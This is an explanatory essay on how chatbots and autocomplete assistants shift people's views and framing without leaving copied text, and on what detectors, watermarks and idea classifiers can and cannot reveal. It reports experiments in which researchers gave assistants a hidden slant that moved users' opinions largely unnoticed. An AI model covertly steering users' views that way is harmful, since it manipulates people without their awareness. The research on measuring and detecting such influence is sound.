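# How AI Influences Human Thinking Without Leaving Detectable Text, and How to Measure It

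## What it means for AI to influence thinking without leaving text

Today's chatbots answer typed messages using large language models, systems that learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. People use them to think as well as to write. They ask for arguments, outlines, objections or a second opinion, and then write in their own words. This help can change what a person thinks or writes even when none of the AI's sentences appear in the final text.

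A writer has an essay due on whether her town should close its centre to cars. She asks a chatbot for the main arguments on each side, reads the answer, closes the window and writes twelve hundred words herself. Her essay rests on air quality and lost trade for shopkeepers, the first two points in the chatbot's answer. She might have chosen those two anyway. She might also have thought to write about her mother, who cannot walk far from the bus stop, if the chatbot's answer had not already given her enough to say.

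*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested almost this situation. Its 200 American participants read a stranger's dilemma, and 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Everyone then typed advice into an editor that blocked pasting. Among those who had chatted, the advice was closer in meaning to the participant's own chat than to another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. Yet the longest run of content words shared by advice and chat averaged only about one and a half, so a search for copied sentences would have found almost nothing.

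### Influence as a difference

Influence, as the word is used from here on, means the difference between what a person thinks or writes after using AI and what she would have thought or written without it. The definition applies a standard idea from statistics. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on one person as the difference between two outcomes. For the essay writer:

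influence = Y(with the chatbot) − Y(without the chatbot)

Here Y is whatever one chooses to measure, such as her support for the closure on a scale from 0 to 10. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic programme. Nobody will ever know what the same child would have scored after a year on the standard one.

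A single finished essay cannot show whether AI influenced the writer's thinking, partly because the text doesn't record how it was written. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes one writer who asks an AI only to correct the grammar, another who accepts an AI's outline but writes every sentence, and a third who develops the essay in a long dialogue with the system. Even a full record of the writing process would not settle the question. If a writer saved her chat and filmed herself typing, an investigator would know which arguments she had read but not which of them she would have found on her own.

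Having her write the essay twice, once with the chatbot and once without, doesn't help much either. If she starts without it, the second essay builds on the first, and if she starts with it, she can't forget what she read. Holland explained that comparing a subject with itself works when its response stays the same over time and the first treatment doesn't affect the response to the second. These conditions are plausible for a light switch, another of his examples, but much less so for a person making up her mind.

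### Random assignment and control groups

Comparing groups gets around the problem. Suppose 400 people are about to write about the town centre, and a coin toss decides whether each person gets the chatbot or joins a control group that works without it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar on average in age, politics, writing skill and everything nobody measured. If average support for the closure ends at 5.6 in the chatbot group and 5.0 in the control group, the best estimate of the chatbot's average influence is 0.6 points, though its influence on any one person remains unknown. Chance can still leave the groups somewhat unequal, especially when they are small, so researchers report a margin of error with the difference.

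Comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who chose not to can't establish that the chatbot caused the differences in their essays. Those who chose to use it may have been less sure of their opinions or less interested in the subject, and so would have written different essays even without it.

Comparing the same people before and after they use AI can also mislead. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, even participants who never used a chatbot shifted gradually across the three tasks towards putting personal interests ahead of social ones. Without that group, the researchers would have attributed the shift to the chatbots.

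An effect is always relative to some alternative, so the choice of control group also determines what an experiment measures. The control group in that experiment read a fixed AI-written passage about the dilemma, so the result shows what conversation adds to reading. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about travel while the others discussed public policy with one, which separates the effect of the discussion from the effect of using a chatbot. Neither design compares AI with a source such as a library book, which the essay writer might have used instead.

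People steer their own conversations, even in a good experiment. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to have an uncivil political chat. The two are unlikely to have the same conversation. Random assignment therefore shows the effect of sending people into a certain kind of conversation, but not, without further assumptions, which of the things said in it changed their minds.

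### Ideas and prose

A text's origin is separate from influence and has two parts, ideas and prose. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words that say it. A person or an AI can supply each part, which gives four combinations.

| Ideas from | Prose from | Example |
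|---|---|---|
| A person | A person | A columnist works out an argument on a walk and types it up at home. |
| An AI | A person | The essay writer takes her arguments from a chatbot and writes every sentence herself. |
| A person | An AI | A manager lists her reasons for a decision and has a chatbot turn them into a memo. |
| An AI | An AI | A student pastes in the assignment and hands in the reply. |

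Real examples of AI ideas in human prose are hard to collect because writers seldom document them. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore created their own examples by having 17 computer science graduate students and faculty members write 50 stories from the outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the stories themselves.

The reverse combination, human ideas in AI prose, came up in public in August 2026, after a detector classed a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied that of course he had used AI. The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece, saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Gigot published no chat logs or other evidence from the writing process, so outsiders could not check the claim.

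Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that the newest models often recognise AI ideas in human prose. But identifying an idea as an AI's doesn't measure how much the AI influenced the writer. The chatbot may give the essay writer an argument she would have thought of a minute later, in which case its influence is close to nil.

AI suggestions can also influence writers who disagree with them. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with an AI assistant that offered sentences as they typed. Two of them described disagreeing with suggestions and then feeling moved to argue against them. Such a rebuttal is the writer's own idea in the writer's own words, but it might not exist without the AI.

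### Three outcomes that can move separately

Experiments on influence mostly measure view shifts, framing, or collective diversity. A view shift is a change in a person's stated attitude or belief. Framing is the choice of which aspects, topics and reasons a person treats as relevant to a question. Collective diversity, which only a group can have, is how much the group's ideas differ from one another, regardless of the quality of each idea. A fall in collective diversity is called homogenization.

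An invented example shows why one measure cannot substitute for another. Suppose we knew how strongly each of five residents would support closing the town centre to cars, on a scale from 0 to 10, both without a chatbot and after consulting one.

| Resident | Support without AI | Main reason without AI | Support with AI | Main reason with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | Lost trade | 3 | Lost trade |
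| Ben | 4 | Disabled access | 4 | Lost trade |
| Carla | 5 | Bus service | 5 | Air quality |
| Dev | 6 | Children's safety | 6 | Air quality |
| Ewa | 8 | Noise | 7 | Air quality |

Average support is 5 in both cases, so a pollster who asked only for the rating would report no view shift, even though Ana and Ewa have each moved by a point in opposite directions. The number of reasons has fallen from five to two. The framing has also changed, because nobody mentions disabled people or children anymore, and a council reading the residents' letters would get a different idea of what the closure involves.

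AI can also shift people in the same direction without making them more alike. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people who had chatted moved towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the control group on a six-point questionnaire scale, but the researchers detected no convergence in the advice these people wrote or in how they ranked their values. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest convergence, so it is weak evidence that none took place. It is better evidence that a shared shift doesn't necessarily make people more alike.

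Researchers who study group discussion also keep such measures separate. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that overall opinion change did not differ between people who had reflected with an AI and those in two other conditions. The researchers measured convergence separately, as the change in distance between the most extreme opinions in each group, and there they saw a hint that the reflection might prepare people for deeper consensus.

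### Influence is not in itself harm

A good teacher is supposed to change how her students think. A book on town planning could have given the essay writer the same two arguments as the chatbot, and a search engine's ranking affects which arguments she meets first. Newspapers have long done something similar to framing. Bhat and colleagues cite the political scientist Bernard Cohen's remark that the press may not succeed in telling people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about.

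AI can also move people towards the truth. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. On policy questions the truth is often in dispute, so Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as the standard for judging changes of opinion. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models from 2025. Most participants discussed policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and average opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in those polls.

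That is only partly reassuring. Unlike the polls, the chats did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. People may also have moved in the same direction as informed citizens for different reasons.

The same researchers cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search. If that holds widely, the fact that chatbots change minds is not enough reason to worry about them. Several features might make AI a special case, and each can be tested.

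AI may give many people much the same input, because a few companies supply the most popular chatbots, whereas a town has many teachers and a library full of authors who disagree. Rahman and colleagues compared texts by cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning on which 1 is the maximum. Replies from the same model to different people about the same dilemma scored 0.88 to 0.90, while the messages those people typed scored 0.49 to 0.56. Switching models may not add much variety, since the six that Hewitt and colleagues tested had similar effects on opinion. But *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) reports that help from one model made people's ideas more alike than the control group's, while a condition with two models kept the usual diversity. The effect on a whole society also depends on how many people ask AI for ideas.

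Studies differ on whether people notice AI's influence on their thinking. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control, and one denied being influenced because they had rejected some of the suggestions. But in an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44% of those who discussed policy with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views. Awareness may well depend on the setting. A fair test would also ask newspaper readers whether they noticed being influenced by headlines.

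It is technically easy for a provider to choose a chatbot's slant. Bhat and colleagues instructed an assistant based on GPT-3 to favour or criticise social media, and its suggestions took the assigned side. An author can slant a book too, but critics can all read the same book, whereas chats are private and no two are identical. Conversation may also be more persuasive than print. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a fixed message from it, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. However, those models were instructed to persuade, and Hewitt and colleagues observed comparatively modest changes of opinion without such instructions. An experiment could settle whether a slanted chatbot changes its users' opinions more than an equally slanted newspaper changes its readers' by giving the newspaper to the control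 group.

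## What text detectors, watermarks and idea detectors can see

Suppose the essay writer hands in her twelve hundred words on the town centre, and her teacher wants to know whether a chatbot contributed. The teacher could run a detector, check for a watermark, inspect the file's metadata or ask for a log of the writing. These tools examine the wording or how it got onto the page, but the writer chose the wording and typed it herself. Another detector, available since October 2026, is meant to identify where a text's ideas came from, and the newest general-purpose models can attempt the same judgement.

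### Prose classifiers

A prose classifier learns from examples. Its makers collect texts that people wrote, often before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and have language models write others. Training adjusts the classifier to give the AI texts high scores and the human texts low ones, based on whatever patterns of wording distinguish them. The makers then choose a threshold score above which a text counts as AI. To set it, they run the classifier on texts that people almost certainly wrote and decide what share it may wrongly flag, for example 1%. This share is called the false-positive rate.

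Classifiers of this kind are now very good at recognising AI prose. When Rajendhran and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on large collections of test documents, it flagged 97.3% of the texts that AI had both conceived and written, and 0.3% of wholly human ones. Untrained readers are less reliable. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to tell GPT-4o's texts from human ones. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

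The essay writer wrote her own sentences, so a prose classifier should call her essay human, and it would be right about the prose. At most, a name or phrase from the chatbot's answer might raise the score. Pangram flagged four of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines in a study by Rajendhran and colleagues, probably because the outlines contained names typical of AI fiction, such as Mara.

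Prose classifiers also flag texts in which AI changed little besides the wording. In one collection of student essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% after an AI made minor corrections and 94.3% after an AI rewrote them without changing the content. A teacher who treated these flags as a measure of influence could suspect a student who had his own ideas and used AI to fix his grammar, and clear a student who got her arguments from a chatbot but wrote the essay herself.

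### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI provider adds to a text while the model is writing it. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known scheme in 2023. Before each new word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to choose a set of favoured words from the vocabulary, then nudges the model towards them. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often pieces of words.) Readers notice little, because a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. Anyone who has the key can check for the watermark by working out which words were favoured at each step and counting how many of them appear in the text.

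A person who doesn't know the key will also use favoured words, but only as often as chance predicts. The test therefore compares the count with the number expected by chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of words in the text, G is how many of them are favoured, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step. The z-score is how many standard deviations G is from its expected value.

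Take a chatbot answer of 400 words and a scheme that favours half the vocabulary. Chance predicts 200 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 10. If the count is 280, z is 8. An unmarked text gets a z above 4 only about once in 30,000 times, so a score of 8 leaves almost no doubt. (The formula treats words as independent. Repeated phrases break that assumption, and a practical detector has to allow for them.)

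In her 1,200-word essay, the expected count of favoured words by chance is 600, with a standard deviation of about 17. A count of 609 gives a z of 0.5, which is ordinary. Her two main arguments came from a watermarked answer, but the watermark was in the chatbot's word sequence, and she wrote a new one. Reusing a few names or short phrases from the answer would hardly change the count.

A low score doesn't even establish that a person wrote the prose, because the provider may not use a watermark or the teacher may not have the right key.

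### Signed metadata and writing logs

A program can attach a statement to a file about how the file was made, such as which software produced it and when. The program computes a short fingerprint of the content, then signs the fingerprint and the statement together with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither has changed since. The best-known standard for this, C2PA, comes from an industry coalition, and companies have applied it mainly to images and video.

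A valid signature shows who vouches for the statement, but not whether the statement covers everything relevant. The essay writer's word processor could truthfully certify that she typed every sentence, and the chatbot's provider could sign its answer as AI-generated, but neither signature would connect the essay to the answer.

Writing logs record keystrokes, deletions, pasted passages and the time of each. They help distinguish a paragraph written over an hour from one that appeared all at once. The essay writer's log would correctly show ordinary composition. Logs of the 50 stories would probably look much the same, since their writers spent one to two hours on each.

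A log that includes the chat is much more useful. It might show that the chatbot mentioned air quality at ten past four and that she began her paragraph on it half an hour later. This establishes that she was exposed to the idea, but not that it influenced her. Chat logs can sometimes show whose idea a particular point was, but Rajendhran and colleagues point out that once a person and a model have repeatedly revised each other's ideas, it is unclear how finely to divide the credit.

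### How IdeaLens detects ideas

Nobody has a large set of documents with reliable labels showing who thought of the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore kept a prose detector's labels and changed the new classifier's input. They built this classifier, IdeaLens (released in October 2026), in four steps.

1. They collected about a million English web documents of at least 500 words that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as wholly human or wholly AI. They left out mixed documents and assumed that in the others the ideas and the prose had the same source.
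2. Google's Gemini models reduced each document to an outline, usually of 12 to 16 items. Each item has a role, such as "Evidence" or "Rebuttal", and a short description of the content.
3. A Gemini model reworded every outline without seeing the document, to remove any remaining traces of the author's style.
4. The researchers trained a language model to predict Pangram's original label from the reworded outline alone.

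They also trained a comparison model, ProseLens, on the same documents and labels, but gave it the full text instead of outlines. If the two models disagree about a document, the difference in input should be the cause, because the rest of their training was the same.

Pangram 4 classed only 0.3% of the reworded outline text from human documents as human, so the rewording left little human style in it. IdeaLens could still separate the human documents from the AI ones almost perfectly.

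A first experiment checked whether IdeaLens really follows ideas. AI models wrote every document in it, but from human plans of increasing detail.

| What the AI received from a human document | Flagged by IdeaLens |
|---|---|
| The topic | 94.9% |
| Genre, audience and tone as well | 91.1% |
| The main themes as well | 86.1% |
| The order of the parts as well | 78.9% |
| The full outline, as a starting point | 23.6% |
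| The full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% |

Pangram 4 flagged at least 92% at every level. When the plans came from AI documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level, so the detail of a plan alone does not explain the fall.

The 50 stories had the opposite combination, AI ideas in human prose. IdeaLens flagged 68% of them, Pangram 8% and ProseLens none. Because there were so few stories, the margin of error for the 68% is wide, from 54% to 79%. Detection was also easier than it would be in most real cases, because the writers were told to follow the outline as closely as possible, keep the order of events and omit no details. On average, the stories retained 94% of the outline. Twelve of the 16 stories that IdeaLens missed contained speculative or fantasy elements, and the missed stories generally added new events or details about the invented world. The experiment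 provides little evidence about essays that mix sources, such as one with two arguments from a chatbot and four from the writer, which IdeaLens would still have to label either human or AI.

On wholly human documents, IdeaLens had an average false-positive rate of 0.6%. It flagged one page in a sample of about 10,000 from 2019, and 0.4% of 3,909 essays by people learning English, but the rate reached 4.8% in one collection of mixed genres. The outlining step varies from run to run, which can change the verdict on documents close to the threshold. When the researchers outlined such documents five times, only 52.5% received the same verdict each time.

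The detector may also quickly become less accurate as new models are released. It recognised 97% of stories by the models in an older test set, but only 51% to 79% of stories by four newer models.

### The disputed op-ed

The IdeaLens paper opens with the dispute over Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed, which Paul Gigot of the *Wall Street Journal* had defended as the author's own argument. Some publishers and conferences now also distinguish between ideas and wording in their rules. Pangram's verdict on the prose can't show whose argument it was, so Rajendhran and colleagues ran IdeaLens on the op-ed and got a score of 98.3% for AI ideas, above the threshold of 86.3%. They stressed that this was a model's prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller had worked.

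The experiment with human plans suggests how the score and Gigot's defence could both be right. IdeaLens flagged 86% of documents in which a person supplied the main themes and the AI filled in the details. If an investor gave a chatbot his long-held opinion about government debt and asked it to build the case, IdeaLens would probably flag the result too. Many of the supporting points would come from the chatbot, even though the opinion was his. We can't use the score to decide how many of those points he must supply before the argument counts as his own.

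### Frontier models as judges

A story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize drew accusations in May 2026 that its author had used AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The author was later cleared of misconduct. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues argued that *Granta* had only been a few months too early in asking a chatbot.

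Models received one document at a time, with no web access and no examples for comparison. Each had to list its evidence, with quotations, and estimate separately what share of the ideas and what share of the prose came from AI. A share of at least one half counted as AI. Ten models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, and a wider group of 72 judged a sample of 860. The table gives the percentage of documents in the sample for which each judge correctly identified the source of the ideas.

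| Judge | Human ideas, human prose | AI ideas, human prose | AI ideas, AI prose | Human ideas, AI prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 89.2 | 99.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100.0 | 72.0 | 91.3 | 96.6 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 98.0 | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.6 | 64.0 | 88.5 | 95.9 | 87.0 |
| IdeaLens | 100.0 | 68.0 | 83.8 | 93.4 | 86.3 |
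| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.6 | 30.0 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 79.5 |

Models have quickly become better at identifying the source of ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 54%, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. On prose, the five models in the table averaged 93% to 94%. They did worst on human ideas in AI prose, where they identified the source of the prose correctly 77% to 81% of the time. Part of the reason is that the datasets count a text as AI prose after even a light AI edit. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words.

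The results for AI ideas in human prose come from the same 50 stories that Rajendhran and colleagues used, and the two research teams share several members. The results therefore add a second group of judges to one small test, which has not yet been replicated with new writers. The 50 stories also strongly affect the averages, because each of the four cases counts for a quarter. They account for nearly all of the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon.

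Fable 5.2 identified 49 of the 50 stories, which is impressive even though the test is small. It is unlikely to have learned the answers during its main training, because its stated knowledge cutoff was in June 2026 and the stories came out in October. But a high score on these stories means little unless the judge also avoids flagging human work. The small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also identified 49, but it attributed the ideas to AI in 14.5% of wholly human documents and in about half of those with human ideas and AI prose. A prose detector called Desklib-academic flagged 42 of the stories, more than IdeaLens, but it also flagged 39% of ordinary human texts.

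The strongest models very rarely attributed people's ideas to AI. On 9,687 English documents by people, Gemini 4 Carbon never made this error, while GPT-6.1 Sol made it on 0.05% and Opus 5.5 on 0.07%, compared with 0.21% for IdeaLens. Fable 5.2 was too expensive to run on the full set. It made no such errors on the 229 human documents in the sample, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.3%.

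False-positive rates are harder to establish for recent writing. Desai and colleagues also tested five models on 812 news articles from November 2026 that Pangram had labelled human. Four models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles, and the fifth, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, flagged 20.6%. Nobody could confirm who wrote the articles, so some may contain AI text.

Unlike IdeaLens, these models also give reasons. For one of the 50 stories, about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 put the AI's share of the ideas at 90%, citing the story's stock choices and the moral stated at the end. It put the AI's share of the prose at only 10%, citing slips such as "mistook greatness with size". A teacher can check whether such features are in the text, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. For example, Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained an early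 date, but when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, its verdicts changed no more often than when they reran the same prompt.

The models can also identify which company's model produced a wholly AI-written text. Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers didn't test this on human prose containing AI ideas, so it is unknown whether the models could trace a borrowed outline to a particular chatbot.

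### Which kinds of influence still escape detection

Prose classifiers, watermarks and signed metadata still can't detect AI's influence on what a person thinks, except through an occasional borrowed name or phrase. But if someone takes most of the ideas in a long text from an AI, the best models of late 2026 can now often recognise this, even when the person wrote every sentence themselves.

A person's writing may not reveal that their opinion has changed. In the earlier example of the five residents, Ana's support for closing the town centre rose from 2 to 3 after she consulted a chatbot. Her letter to the council would give her present view and perhaps her reasons, but neither its wording nor its outline would show her earlier view. A model could correctly judge every idea in the letter to be human and still miss that she had changed her mind. Knowing that she wrote the letter wouldn't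 help either. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews, but that doesn't show what the reviewers would have concluded without AI.

Detectors also miss topics that a writer leaves out. Ben's main reason changed from disabled access to lost trade after he used the chatbot. An outline of his second letter lists lost trade but not disabled access. The same outline would fit a letter by someone who had never thought about disabled access.

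Short texts give a detector less evidence. Among wholly AI-written documents, IdeaLens detected 87.5% of those under 500 words and 90.4% of the longer ones. The gap was wider in one collection that included essays, news and reviews, where it detected 76.5% of the shorter documents and 97.5% of the longer ones. The stories with AI ideas in human prose averaged 837 words, and neither study tested that combination in comments or short letters. A three-sentence comment may contain only one idea, which many people could have had on their own.

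### Why a typical AI idea doesn't prove that AI supplied it

IdeaLens learns which ideas are typical of AI documents. Rajendhran and colleagues found that it gives high AI scores to details that could apply to almost anything, claims that go beyond their evidence and accounts that leave out downsides. It rates sources a reader could look up and details that affect the conclusion as more human. In their examples, a person's camera review mentions that the battery hatch is out of reach when the camera is on a tripod, while an AI review of a speaker mentions "premium audio fidelity". But a bored student can also write in generalities, and a chatbot can make a precise, unusual point if asked.

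Some ideas are typical of AI because they are common among people, and the models learned from people's writing. Air quality, for example, is an obvious reason to close a town centre to cars. A writer with an empty chat history may also have picked up an AI's idea by borrowing an argument from an AI-generated article. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026.

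Even when a detector performs as well as it did in testing, the share of its flags that are correct depends on which essays it checks. If 100 of 1,000 essays follow an AI outline in the student's own words, and IdeaLens catches 68% of these and wrongly flags 0.6% of the others, it will produce about 68 correct flags and 5 false ones. If the false positive rate is instead 4.8%, as in the worst collection, it will produce about 43 false flags, and nearly two in five flagged students will not have followed an AI outline. The rate might well be unusually high for an assignment that invites everyone to make the same few obvious points.

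Suppose the detector makes no mistakes and the chatbot did offer the idea. Suppose also that 40 of 100 people writing without a chatbot would use the air-quality argument, and 60 of 100 similar people would use it after consulting one. If the chatbot dissuades nobody from using the argument, 20 of those 60 writers use it because of the chatbot, and the other 40 would have used it anyway. For any one of the 60, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is one in three. Nobody can tell from the essays alone which 20 they are, and the figure of 40 has to come from a control group.

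## Measuring whether AI writing help shifts a person's views

An experiment with a control group can detect an average shift in people's views, even though Ana's letter to the council couldn't show that hers had changed. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023, mostly with assistants they deliberately slanted.

### The basic experiment

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a question on which people disagree but can still change their minds.
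2. Give the assistant a known slant, and check that its suggestions really lean that way.
3. Assign people at random to write with the assistant or without it.
4. Let them write.
5. Ask for their opinion among unrelated questions, so that they are less likely to guess what the study is about.

The slant gives researchers a direction to look in, since opposite shifts like Ana's and Ewa's cancel out in an average.

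In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment with GPT-3 and 1,506 people in the United States. Participants wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Whenever someone in the assisted groups paused for three quarters of a second, GPT-3 suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. The researchers gave GPT-3 a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad. GPT-3 tended to drop this slant when a participant argued strongly the other way, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side.

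Afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Researchers often express such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The d was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 in the other direction for the critical one. Most psychologists would call both effects small.

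The essays differed far more (d = 0.5) than the opinions did. Anyone who inferred the writers' views from their essays would have estimated the shift in views at more than twice its actual size. Some people probably accepted the AI's sentences to save time, without agreeing with them.

The two opposite slants also help rule out the possibility that having any assistant at all shifts people's views, for example by putting them in a better mood and so making them more favorable toward social media. That would have moved both assisted groups the same way, but they moved apart. An experiment with only one slant needs a group with a neutral assistant to check this. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) included such a group when testing whether an assistant's gender bias carries over into students' career plans, although it measured the essays and not the students'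 views.

Participants may also guess a study's purpose and give the answer they think the researchers want. About 14% of Jakesch's participants suspected that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. If all of these people in the favourable group said "good" to please the researchers, when only 35% would have said so otherwise, the group's share of "good" answers would rise by about nine points, nearly the whole observed difference. This assumption is extreme, especially as most participants considered the suggestions balanced. Still, asking for the opinion days later, in a survey that seems unrelated, would be a better safeguard than a few distracting questions.

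### Two larger experiments in 2026

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

The first experiment had 1,485 participants, who wrote about standardized testing in education. A control group wrote alone, and a second group received suggestions of about 24 words from a version of GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. This average doesn't show how many people changed their views or by how much. Half of them moving by one point would produce a shift of about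 that size, and so would an eighth of them switching from a firm no to a firm yes.

The assistant also shifted people's views more than the list did, which suggests that new information was not the only cause. However, the groups also differed in their exposure to that information, because participants could skim the list once and forget it, while the assistant's suggestions kept appearing as they wrote and continued their own sentences. Showing the list beside the editor throughout would make the comparison fairer.

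In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assisted groups used a version of GPT-4 slanted towards one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant types "In my view" and the assistant continues that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Assisted participants' opinions moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not move.

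Measuring opinions weeks in advance solves a problem that Jakesch and colleagues faced in 2023. They worried that people who had just stated an opinion would feel committed to it, so they waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought before it. The assistant seems to have influenced even these recollections, which differed between the groups by 14% of a standard deviation. The assistant can't change an answer recorded weeks earlier, and many people will have forgotten their answer by the time they do the writing task.

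All these experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shifts may have been brief. They also used models that are old by late 2026 standards. A newer model would probably keep to its slant more consistently than GPT-3 did and argue better, which might increase the effect. The larger shift with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is not good evidence of this, though, because the topics and answer scales also differed.

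### Why didn't warnings help?

About three quarters of the assisted participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, only 30% of people whose opinion the slant opposed noticed it, compared with 10% of those whose opinion it supported.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants before they wrote and others immediately afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift, but the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If each of the four conditions had about 275 people, and individual changes had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error for the difference between warned and unwarned people would be about 0.17 points. A warning that reduced a half-point shift by a quarter, or 0.125 points,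 could easily go undetected.

Warnings can work in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, and warnings that it was biased towards the opposing party made it less persuasive. A warning that names a political opponent may be stronger than one that mentions bias in general. It may also be easier for people to discount an argument when it clearly comes from a chatbot. A writer who has worked a suggestion into her own paragraph may later remember the reason as hers, so a warning about the assistant wouldn't lead her to doubt it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but a researcher could do so by giving the same two warnings to people who chat with an AI and people who write with one.

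### People who accepted no suggestions

Roughly 30% of the assisted participants in the first 2026 experiment never accepted a suggested word, so a record of accepted suggestions would show no AI contribution to their essays. Yet their views reportedly shifted too. If so, AI suggestions can change a person's opinion even when she rejects all of them.

Accounts of this finding differ in an important detail. Dolan writes that the shift occurred among these people, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes it similarly. But Dolan also quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean only that the average included them. An average over everyone is weak evidence about the 30%, as some arithmetic shows:

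0.7 × (shift among acceptors) + 0.3 × (shift among non-acceptors) = 0.5

If the non-acceptors didn't move at all, the acceptors must have moved by 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71 points. If the non-acceptors moved by 0.25, the acceptors moved by about 0.61. Both are believable, so the researchers need to look at the non-acceptors separately.

Separating participants who accepted suggestions from those who accepted none creates a new difficulty, because researchers randomly assigned the assistant but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, where about one in four people accepted nothing, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. Bhat and colleagues likewise describe writers deciding whether to accept suggestions based on whether they agree with them. The people who accepted nothing are therefore likely to include a disproportionate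 number who already opposed the AI's position. The control group contains similar people, but researchers can't identify them because they had no suggestions to reject.

Suppose the control group's average support for standardized tests is 3.0, and the non-acceptors would have averaged 2.4 without the assistant. If its suggestions raise their average by 0.3, they finish at 2.7. Compared with the control group, they would seem to have moved away from the AI's view when they had moved towards it. The comparison can also show a shift where there was none. Some people may reject suggestions because they already support the tests and have plenty to say. If most non-acceptors were like this and the group averaged 3.5, they would appear to have moved half a point towards the AI's view without changing their minds.

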